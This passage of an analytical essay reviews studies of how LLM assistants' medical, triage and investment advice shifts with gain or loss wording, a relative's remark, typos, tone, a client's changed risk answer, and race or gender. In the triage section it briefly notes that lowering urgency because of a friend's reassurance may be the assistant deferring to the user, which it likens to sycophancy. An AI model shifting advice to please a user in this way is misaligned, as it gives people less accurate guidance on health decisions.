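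One can read these results as a mild drift in caution. The loss wording raised the models' risk scores by a modest average of 0.285 on the five-point scale. Three human raters, who did not know which wording had produced each reply, saw a similar difference of 0.27 in how risky the replies made the action look. The models almost never recommended an action under one wording and advised against it under the other. Many of the decisions were also hard to judge from the information given. The student's prompt, for instance, omits the chance of passing the exam while keeping the job, the same kind of gap Gigerenzer found in the surgery example. An adviser could reasonably be unsure about that decision, and a small effect of wording would then be enough to turn "I'm not sure" into "probably not".

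On the other reading, the wording affects whether a person is told what to do. "Uncertain" leaves the student to make up her own mind, whereas "no" advises her to keep the job. Switching from the gain wording to the loss wording changed "uncertain" to "no" in about one comparison in five. In another one in ten, she would have received an endorsement under the gain wording but not under the loss wording. Human raters also found the replies to loss wordings more directive, by 0.32 points, but not significantly more certain.

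The low reversal rate is weaker evidence for the mild reading than it looks. Suppose a model's leaning towards the action can be scored, and the model answers yes above +1, no below −1 and uncertain in between. If the loss wording lowers every score by 0.5, a decision at +1.2 changes from yes to uncertain and one at −0.8 changes from uncertain to no. No decision can reverse, because that would require a drop of more than 2. The 0.63% reversal rate therefore shows mainly that the wording seldom moves a model across its whole uncertain range. A model that readily answers "uncertain" could be very sensitive to wording and still hardly ever reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reversed its recommendation, but it changed category in more than a fifth of comparisons.

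The same sketch is a reason not to treat 32.4% as a measure of how strongly wording affects a model's view, since a tiny shift changes the category if the leaning is already close to a boundary. The evidence fits a modest shift in assessment that often changes the recommendation. A developer trying to find the cause should look at the size of the shift. The recommendation matters more to the person asking, and a test that counted only reversals would miss nearly all the changes in it.

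The shift was also larger when the odds were poor. At a 20% chance of success, the loss wording raised the risk score by 0.535 points, compared with 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. This may be because the loss wording at 20% odds mentions an 80% chance of failure, while the gain wording mentions only a 20% chance of success. The shift would most affect people considering options with poor odds, such as an experimental treatment or a risky career change.

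In real use, people choose their own wording. Someone frightened of a treatment may be more likely to write about the chance that it will fail, and the assistant's extra caution would then reinforce the fear. The benchmark did not test this, because the researchers assigned the wordings.

The researchers also ran a version in which the prompt told the model to work out both probabilities and to disregard whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. The recommendation still changed category in 22.8% of comparisons, about three times the rate of repeat variation. A defender of the models could argue, in Gigerenzer's spirit, that the wording is a clue to the patient's preferences or her doctor's doubts, but that cannot justify the changes that occurred when the model was told to disregard the wording.

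### Rewriting the odds before the model answers

The more successful remedy is to convert every version of a problem into one standard form before choosing. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1986 that people would choose consistently if they did this, and they called the standard form a canonical representation. Vision does something like this automatically, so a white plate seen from an angle in poor light still looks round and white. People do not do this with odds unless something prompts them to.

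Zhang and colleagues did the conversion for the models. They replaced the sentence about the odds with one that always gave the 60% chance of a positive outcome first, then the 40% chance of no positive outcome. In the repeated runs, category changes fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the average difference in risk scores nearly disappeared.

A drop to this level is expected because the rewriting makes the gain and loss prompts for a scenario identical. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% that the researchers had measured as variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The experiment shows that a system can avoid the problem by reliably rewriting the odds before they reach the model, and that this works much better than telling the model to ignore the wording. It does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording.

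The researchers knew the odds in every scenario and could insert them into a prepared sentence, but an assistant would have to find them in what the user wrote. That may be easy with "a 40% chance that it won't work", but a patient might write that her surgeon says most people do fine, and the assistant would have to invent a percentage. Many personal decisions, such as the nurse's decision about whether to leave her job, come with no odds at all. The remedy would not help her, and it would not correct a model's lean towards "no" when she asks a yes/no question.

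Even when the odds are clear, stating both figures may not be neutral. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave patients both survival and mortality figures at one month, one year and five years, using the lung cancer data without naming the disease. Their choices matched those expected from people shown only the mortality figures. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both kinds of figure leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival. A standard sentence giving both figures could likewise tilt an assistant's advice, and a consistency test would not detect the tilt because it would be the same for every user. Comparing several standard forms, such as one that puts the failure figure first, would show whether the choice of form matters.

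There is still a good case for giving both figures, as Gigerenzer recommends and standards for patient decision aids require. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a study in which people decided most accurately when they received absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction in mortality together. But the two figures in the rewritten prompts describe the same option, and neither is the student's chance of passing if she keeps her job. An assistant that gives her the same answer under both wordings may still be guessing that chance.

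## Emergency care advice that shifts with a relative's remark

People who describe symptoms to an assistant often mention what someone close to them thinks. Unlike a switch between gain and loss wording, a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" might add information. The stakes can also be higher, because the person may be deciding whether to go to hospital that night.

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that gives health guidance, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on gpt-5-mini, and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* in February. They wanted to know whether remarks like the friend's would change its triage, its advice on how urgently someone needs care.

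### Sixty cases in sixteen versions

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two forms, one with only symptoms and history, and one that added objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors placed each of the 60 vignettes on a four-level scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half the vignettes had a single right level. The other half were borderline, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, and the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

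ChatGPT Health received each vignette in 16 versions, which covered all combinations of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message quoted a friend or relative, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as insurance, transport or work. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

In the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The paper's abstract attributes the increase to family or friends who played down the symptoms, but according to the methods section some of the remarks were false alarms, and the analysis pools the two kinds. Just over half of the shifts (21 of 40) were towards less urgent care, so the experiment is better evidence that remarks change the advice than that they delay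 treatment. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted.

The researchers never sent the same prompt twice, so they could not directly measure how much responses vary by chance. The 3.3% rate for prompts without a remark is a rough substitute. Those prompts differed in the patient's race, gender and obstacles to care, yet the responses seldom departed from the baseline, so chance is unlikely to explain a rate four times as high when a remark was included.

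### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not. There were 8 shifts and 232 non-shifts without a remark, and 32 shifts and 208 non-shifts with one, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model in which each vignette has its own tendency to shift. Some vignettes hardly ever shift whatever the message contains, and pooling them with the rest dilutes the effect. A shift was four times as likely with a remark, not 11.7 times as likely, and the difference was ten percentage points.

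The whole interval lies well above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the advice for a vignette shifts 2% of the time without a remark, the bottom of the interval implies that it shifts 7% of the time with a remark, and the top implies 43%. The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only 40 shifts, from the two forms of 15 borderline scenarios.

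The tests of race and gender found no significant effect, but their intervals are also wide. Among clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one. The counts for women and men were identical to those for Black and white patients, respectively. In one vignette, about a patient with diabetes and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight responses to Black patients and one of eight to white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

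The researchers also concluded that remarks mattered only in borderline cases. In clear cases, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the advice was not urgent enough in 20 of 112 responses without a remark and 15 of 112 with one. However, this compares different outcomes, because the researchers counted any shift in borderline cases but only advice that was not urgent enough in clear ones. The count for clear cases could stay much the same if reassuring remarks lowered the urgency in some of them and alarming remarks raised it in others.

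### Whether the remark is evidence

A friend's remark, like the sister's opinion in the nurse's case, can be weak evidence. Suppose one in five people with certain symptoms needs the emergency department, and friends tell 60% of those people and 80% of the others that it is nothing serious. After hearing the remark, an adviser should lower the chance of an emergency from 20% to about 16%. The advice should stay the same if the adviser sends people to hospital whenever the chance exceeds 10%, but should change if the cut-off is 18%. ChatGPT Health's shifts in borderline cases roughly fit this pattern.

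The argument assumes that the friend knows something that isn't in the message. An assistant should take it seriously when a husband says his wife has been confused since morning, because that is a symptom, but "My friend said it's nothing serious" gives only a conclusion. If the friend based it on symptoms the patient has already described, it adds no evidence, and an assistant that lowers the urgency because of it is counting the same facts twice. The assistant may also be deferring to the user, who chose to repeat the remark, which would be closer to sycophancy than to weighing evidence.

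How firmly someone states an opinion is a poor guide to how much they know. Yet *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (March 2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when outside opinions in the prompt were assertive, and it advises users to hedge such opinions.

The case for disregarding the remark is strongest when the message contains measurements. One patient in the test had asthma, a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood and a peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) of 320, against a personal best of 520. A friend cannot see a carbon dioxide level, so the friend's view should carry almost no weight once the level is known. The remark should therefore change the advice less when the vignette includes objective findings. The published comparison pools vignettes with and without them, but the researchers have released every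 response, so anyone could run this sharper test by separating the two.

Objective findings deserve this priority only when they bear on the question. In one scenario, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history. It displayed the banner in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with results (all 16 responses) than without them (seven of 16).

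A developer could also let a relative's alarming remark raise the urgency of the advice but never let a reassuring one lower it. This asymmetry is defensible because missing an emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary appointment. However, it would send more healthy people to the doctor, and ChatGPT Health already recommended too much care in 65% of responses to clear non-urgent cases.

### Whether the answer format drove the result

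Critics have focused on a different finding, that ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to the clear emergencies. The 64 responses came from two scenarios, the asthma attack and the diabetic emergency, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test on 27 January, the system sent patients to the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect typical use and said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a British publication for doctors.

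The prompt was unusual. It required the model to answer with one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask questions. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that patients do not write this way and that a forced choice might hide hedging. The researchers acknowledged the limitation but tried no other prompt.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied the answer format. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, included an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 got it right every time in both formats.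 The researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

They withdrew that general claim later in 2026, after running the original 60 vignettes on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
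| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text "miss" on the rewritten cases told the patient to be seen the same day, and often added when to go straight to the emergency department. The models that graded the replies had to file this advice under "24–48 hours", which made free text look worse than letter answers. The retest also used only the baseline version of each vignette, without a relative's remark. ChatGPT Health had erred on one of those same four prompts, so the fair comparison is with 25% rather than 51.6%.

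This is strong evidence against treating 51.6% as the rate at which assistants miss emergencies. It weakens the finding about remarks much less, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same format with and without them. The format alone cannot create a difference between the two conditions, though it could exaggerate one. In a borderline case, a slight shift in an assistant's judgment can change its answer from D to C, whereas two free-text replies might both advise going today and differ only in tone.

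Fraile Navarro and colleagues retested the effect of the remarks by running all 16 versions of the symptom-only asthma and diabetes vignettes on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 versions for asthma and 9 of 16 for diabetes, and its answers varied particularly when the remark was present. Two vignettes are limited evidence, but both were clear emergencies, where the original study had detected no effect.

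The free-text replies also suggest that asking what the friend noticed is a better response to the remark than obeying or ignoring it. In the retest, 37% of the free-text replies asked the patient at least one question.

### What members of the public leave out

None of these tests involved patients or anyone acting as one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults imagined themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some had one model to help them, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use any source, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The paper also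 appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the data date from August to October 2024.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but worse at naming a relevant condition.

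In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Because real users decide what to type, the facts the model receives vary as well as the context.

Simulated users do not reproduce this variation. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, ten repeats of a scenario nearly always produced either all correct or all incorrect answers about the level of care. A developer who relied on such simulations would probably overestimate how consistent the advice is for the public.

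In the trial's best-known example, two people had the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues call the messages very similar, but only the person told to seek emergency care mentioned sudden onset, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that person had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", while the other wrote of a "terrible headache".

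The advice to rest was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent assessment however it began, and GPT-4o could have asked whether it came on suddenly. The pair of exchanges is only anecdotal evidence of inconsistency, though, because nobody reports resending either message to see whether the answer would change anyway. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists different answers to slightly different questions among the trial's findings, but the paper supports this with transcript examples and does not count how often it happened.

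### Typos, spaces and tone

A controlled experiment can avoid the problem of missing facts. In *The Medium is the Message*, a June 2025 MIT study, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical content unchanged. They gave the altered messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, and asked whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or other resource.

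The answer about managing at home was the least stable. Compared with the unaltered messages, dramatic or "colourful" language raised the rate of changed answers by 12.9 percentage points, uncertain language by 9.8, typos by 7.0 and extra spaces by 6.4. The other two answers changed less, and extra spaces had almost no effect on whether the model recommended a test. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a 7 to 9% increase in advice to stay at home, but in the paper that range refers to changes in either direction. Changes towards less care rose by 6.5 points for colourful language and by 1.0 for typos, and the rise for typos was too small to distinguish from zero.

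Tone may be relevant to the advice. A patient who writes "I think I maybe had some chest pain" is less sure of the symptom than one who writes "I had chest pain", and an adviser might reasonably respond differently. The researchers also used a language model to change the tone of the messages, and such rewriting can alter the facts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor check their own 60 rewrites, which a model had produced under instructions to preserve every fact, and eight had changed the content or the urgency. The extra spaces are cleaner evidence, because a simple program inserted them and they give no medical reason to change the advice.

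Whether doctors would do better is less clear than the researchers suggest. In a June 2025 follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues compared four similar models with 36 medical students and concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to another. Because this measure depends on answers varying from case to case, a model that always answered "no" would score zero even though its answer never changed. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home. Counting how often each group changed its answer would be a fairer comparison.

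## Investment advice when the same client answers twice

Researchers who add typos to a message or change its tone try to leave the facts alone, but in investment advice one of the facts is unstable. An adviser needs to know how much risk a client is willing to take, and usually asks. The advice should depend on the answer, but people can answer differently on different days without having changed their minds, just as the nurse might rate her unhappiness at work differently on a Monday and a Friday. The equation at the start does not cover this case because it holds the stated facts fixed.

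### One household, two answers

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much these changes in answers alter the advice. Their main data came from the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the US Federal Reserve interviewed the same households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, the survey asked which of four statements best described the financial risk people were willing to take, from substantial risks for substantial returns down to no risk. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these respondents chose a different statement the second time. Most of those who changed moved by one level, but 7.5% of the whole group moved by two or three.

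The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some of these people had good reason to change their answer. But the average answer barely moved, so the crisis did not simply make everyone more cautious. The researchers also used the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, in which 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later. There was no crisis in between, yet 36% changed their rating by at least two points.

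For the main audit, the researchers drew 800 of the US households, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. They wrote two profiles of each, giving the person's age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and answer to the risk question. One profile had the 2007 answer and the other the 2009 answer, while everything else stayed at its 2007 value. In October 2026 they sent the profiles to seven models from five companies and asked what percentage of the client's financial assets should be in stocks. The table shows how many percentage points the recommendation moved on average.

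| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The figures for all households are lower because nearly six in ten gave the same answer both times. Repeat variation is small, so chance explains little of the swing. A change of one level on the risk question moves the advice by an average of 19.5 to 28.5 points, depending on the model. For the 46-year-old in one sample profile, who has $37,000 in savings, investments and retirement accounts, that would be about $7,200 to $10,500.

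The wording of the request made little difference. The researchers tried telling the model to act in the client's best interest, writing the profile in the client's own voice, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. None of these changed any model's average swing by more than 2.5 points. An evaluator who tested only equivalent wordings would have found these models fairly stable.

In another test, the researchers gave the models 100 households and varied each household's answer from 0 to 10 while keeping the other facts fixed. The recommended share in stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for every client, whatever their age or wealth. Based on what real investors hold, the same households would have had between 26% and 37% in stocks across the whole scale. Real investors' holdings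 are a poor standard for advice, since many people rarely adjust their investments and a good adviser might well respond more strongly than they do.

Human advisers are not an obvious standard for consistency either. Bakshi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an LLM's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as that of human advisers. They also cite evidence that human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Human advice may therefore be steady partly because advisers pay little attention to what clients tell them.

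### How much the advice should move

An adviser who ignored the client's answer to the risk question would give consistent advice, but it wouldn't reflect the client's attitude to risk. Treating each answer as exact would pass all of its randomness on to the portfolio. Classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with errors in tests and questionnaires, offers a way to find the right weight to give the answer between these extremes.

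Suppose each answer is the client's true attitude to risk plus random noise. The reliability of the answers, ρ, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences in attitude. If attitudes stay the same and only the noise changes, the correlation between people's first and second answers estimates ρ. In the US survey, that correlation was 0.47.

The adviser also knows the client's age, wealth and other facts, which partly predict the client's answer. The share of the variation in answers that these facts predict, R², was 0.21. The adviser can start from the predicted answer and then decide how far to move toward the actual one.

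Across all clients, those gaps contain the remaining 1 − R² of the variation. Some of it is real attitude and some is noise. The facts cannot predict random noise, so whatever they did predict was real attitude. That leaves ρ − R² of real attitude in the gaps, and the share of a gap that the adviser should believe is

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

The best estimate of the client's attitude is therefore the predicted answer plus a third of the gap between the predicted and actual answers. When an answer moves by one level and nothing else changes, the estimate should move by a third of a level. If a model would raise the stock share by 27 points for a client known to be one level bolder, an answer that is one level bolder justifies raising it by only 9 points. A perfectly reliable answer gives λ = 1. If the facts already captured everything real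 in the answer, so that R² equalled ρ, λ would be zero and asking the question would add nothing.

Applying the formula to a model requires knowing how it would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. The researchers tried to find this out by adding a line to the prompt saying that answers to the question were very reliable and that almost everyone repeated theirs two years later. This made almost no difference to five of the models, which were 96% to 100% as sensitive to the answer without the line as they were with it. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whereas the formula allows 33%. The models apparently treated a noisy answer as almost perfectly reliable, and their swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the formula would justify.

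That ratio follows almost directly from the sensitivity figures and λ, since 77% divided by 33% is about 2.3 and 100% divided by 33% is about 3. Any doubt about λ is therefore also a doubt about how excessive the swings are. The value of λ rests on three assumptions:

- the noise is unrelated to the client's true attitude;
- the noise is unrelated to the other facts in the profile;
- the correlation between the two answers measures reliability, so attitudes did not really change in between.

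The comparison with the models requires two more assumptions. A model's advice must rise linearly with the client's answer, and its response to the "very reliable" line must match how it would treat an attitude it knew for certain. Nobody can verify the second assumption. The excess would look too large if a model already discounted the answer and ignored the added line, and too small if it took the line as an instruction to rely more heavily on the answer.

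The assumption that attitudes did not change is the easiest to doubt, given the crisis. If some people really had become more or less cautious by 2009, the reliability of the answer is higher than 0.47, and the advice should follow the answer more closely.

| Assumed reliability | Basis | λ | Swing compared with the justified swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | US survey, two years apart | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
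| 0.57 | Basel–Berlin study, six months apart | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | Average for stated measures of risk attitude in the Basel–Berlin study | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single question the researchers know of | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

At 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing is close enough to the justified swing that the difference could be chance, but the other six models still swing too far. We can be fairly confident that most of the models gave the answer too much weight, but much less confident about how much. The measured swing of 24 to 35 points when the answer changed does not depend on how large a swing is justified.

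A single λ may also be wrong for particular groups. In the US survey, 53% of people under 40 changed their answer, compared with 34% of those aged 60 or over. If younger people's answers are noisier, an adviser should give those answers less weight, but the models gave them more. For each point on the 0–10 scale, advice moved by 8.4 points for clients under 40 and by 5.2 for those aged 60 or over. The average swing in the main audit was 20.4 points for the younger group and 10.0 for the older one. This difference is partly defensible because the models limited how much older clients should hold in stocks, however bold they said they were. Younger people may also have changed their minds more often. Poorer households also had larger swings than richer ones, but after the researchers controlled for age, income and education, the effect of wealth was too small to distinguish from zero.

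### A warning, more questions or one question back

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that answers to the risk question are not very reliable. When the researchers added a line with this warning and the fact that about four in ten people chose a different statement a couple of years later, the average swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models and by 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing fell from 11.2 to 5.2 points, close to the 4.6 that the formula would justify.

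The warning nearly removed the swing for that model, but it also changed the advice. On average, the models advised clients who had said they were not willing to take any financial risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%, and advised clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance to hold 6 to 8 points less. The models gave more weight to age, but they mostly moved everyone towards a standard middle portfolio. An adviser that gave every client the same portfolio would have no swing. The researchers therefore compared the swing with how much the advice differed between clients, and by that measure the warning clearly helped only four of the seven models.

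Asking more questions was no better. The researchers added people's answers to three questions from the Basel–Berlin study about how likely they were to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. Six models' swings fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but differences between clients shrank by about as much, and every model recommended fewer stocks. These questions concern particular products, so they do not measure quite the same thing as the original question. Averaging several questions that measure the same thing might work better. In theory, three such questions with a reliability of 0.47 each have a combined reliability of 0.73, but the researchers did not test this.

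Their most successful remedy was to ask the client about the change. They tested this on 200 of the households, showing the models both an earlier answer and today's. In one version, today's answer was one level away from the earlier one. When asked, the client said they had misunderstood the statements and their preference had not changed. In another, the client gave the same new answer but said the change was deliberate. In a third, for comparison, the client repeated the earlier answer and confirmed it. The researchers could then separate how far a mistaken answer moved the advice, which is the unwanted swing, from the response to a real change.

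| What the model received | Unwanted swing | Response to a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Both answers and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Both answers, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The models followed today's answer even though they also had the client's earlier, different answer. The warning roughly halved both the unwanted swing and the response to a real change, because it gave the models no way to tell the two apart, whereas the client's reply did. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked nearly as well as a conversation, with an unwanted swing of 2.0 points, so the benefit came from the information rather than the exchange itself.

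This test was a best case. The researchers supplied the question, so the test does not show that an assistant would ask it unprompted. They also wrote the replies, which stated outright which answer to use, so any model that can follow a plain correction should do well. The question offered clients three explanations for a changed answer: a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. No scripted client chose uncertainty, although it may be the most common honest reply. People are not always good judges of why their views have shifted, as the trolley experiment showed when most participants denied that the advice had influenced them. A question that mentions the previous answer could also lead some people to return to it just to appear consistent. A trial with returning clients is needed to show how much of the benefit remains before such questions become a general standard.

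### When steadier advice overrides the client

The move from 4% to 22% raises a problem that better measurement alone cannot solve. Advisers normally separate a client's capacity to take risk from her willingness to take it. An adviser can assess capacity from her age, income and wealth, but willingness is for the client to decide. An adviser that discounts the client's answer and relies more on her age is using facts about her capacity to correct what she said about her willingness.

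This correction helps a client who ticked the most cautious box by mistake, but if she meant it, the adviser has overruled her. Bakshi and colleagues point out that one answer cannot show whether she meant it, and they prefer remedies that gather more information from her.

The warning discounts an answer crudely, but the formula has the same problem even when an adviser applies it correctly. Suppose a woman says she will take no risk, while people of her age and wealth typically answer one level higher. With λ at 0.33, the formula places her attitude two-thirds of the way up to that level. A model whose advice rises by 27 points per level would then recommend about 18 points more in stocks than if it had used her own answer. The formula would make similar corrections in the other direction for clients who sounded unusually bold, so average advice would barely change and would not reveal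 the problem. The formula minimises the average error across many clients, but she would not have to accept that as a reason to override her refusal to take risk.

Taking her at her word may also be a mistake. She may have refused all risk without knowing how much holding no stocks for 30 years could cost her, and an adviser who never mentioned this would be serving her badly. But the adviser can explain it and let her decide, instead of quietly building the correction into the recommendation. Bakshi and colleagues argue that a company that discounts clients' answers should do so in a separate calculation that others can check, and should be able to explain the adjustment to the client.

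### Race, gender and the same question asked again

A client's race is a much weaker reason to change investment advice than a changed answer about risk, which is itself a debatable reason. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study by Swarn Chatterjee, Brenda Cude and Gianni Nicolini, who gave three invented cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They changed only the person's race and gender within each case. A 30-year-old with an unemployed spouse and two children asked how much to keep for emergencies, a 67-year-old retiree asked how much to withdraw from savings each year, and another 30-year-old with low risk tolerance had $300,000 to invest.

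ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds when the person was a woman or African American. According to Quartz (2026), DeepSeek advised an African American man to put 75% of his portfolio in bonds, but advised 30% for a white man or a white woman. The difference is hard to defend because their finances and stated attitudes were identical. It is unclear who received the worse advice, though, since 75% may well be more suitable for someone with low risk tolerance.

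Chatterjee suggests that a model might recommend a larger emergency fund because a minority man could take longer to find another job. Race would then serve as evidence, much like the friend's remark in the medical cases. But race is a poor substitute for asking how secure the person's job is, because a model that relied on it would make the same adjustment for a tenured professor as for a temporary worker.

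Recommended emergency savings also varied by chatbot, from $19,500 to $37,500 across the seven. The advice on retirement withdrawals was much more uniform. The University of Georgia reports that every chatbot recommended 4% a year for everyone, while Quartz reports that two of them suggested 5% for some profiles. The researchers used the free versions during one week in August 2025. Neither account mentions repeating the prompts, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

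A larger experiment did repeat them and found much smaller effects. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each assessed 1,000 invented investors five times, recommending a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio each time. Depending on the model, 83% to 92% of investors received the same recommendation all five times, and no model recommended both a conservative and an aggressive portfolio to the same investor. Risk tolerance and the length of the investment affected the recommendations most. Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios for women than for otherwise identical men, Gemini recommended slightly more cautious ones for investors who were not white, and GPT 5.5 showed no detectable effect of race or gender. The experiment could have missed small effects.

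Small average effects can still matter in close cases. For one investor near the boundary between two portfolios, the estimated chance that Gemini would recommend the aggressive one was about 37% if he was white and 27% to 29% otherwise. The choice of model probably matters more overall, since all three models agreed on only 73% of investors.

These profiles stated every relevant fact in a fixed order, but real requests are less tidy. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, then simulated the lifetime outcomes of following GPT-5.2's replies. Respondents described their finances in an average of 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

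The researchers also sent each person's request through the whole process five times. The recommended share in stocks had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the answers followed a bell curve, two answers to the same request would differ by about 7 points on average, well above the 0.6 to 4.2 points that Bakshi and colleagues found when they repeated a prompt. Recommended annual spending also varied, with a median standard deviation of $3,220. A second model converted the written advice into numbers. Repeating only that step produced a median standard deviation of 1.6 points for stocks and $335 for spending, so most of the variation came from the advice.

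The two studies used different models, so the gap between them may not be entirely due to the style of the request. But a vague request leaves more for the model to fill in, which it may do differently each time. Tests that use complete profiles and ask for a single number could therefore understate how much advice varies by chance in ordinary use. Even so, this variation was much smaller than the 24 to 35 points that the advice moved when a risk answer changed.

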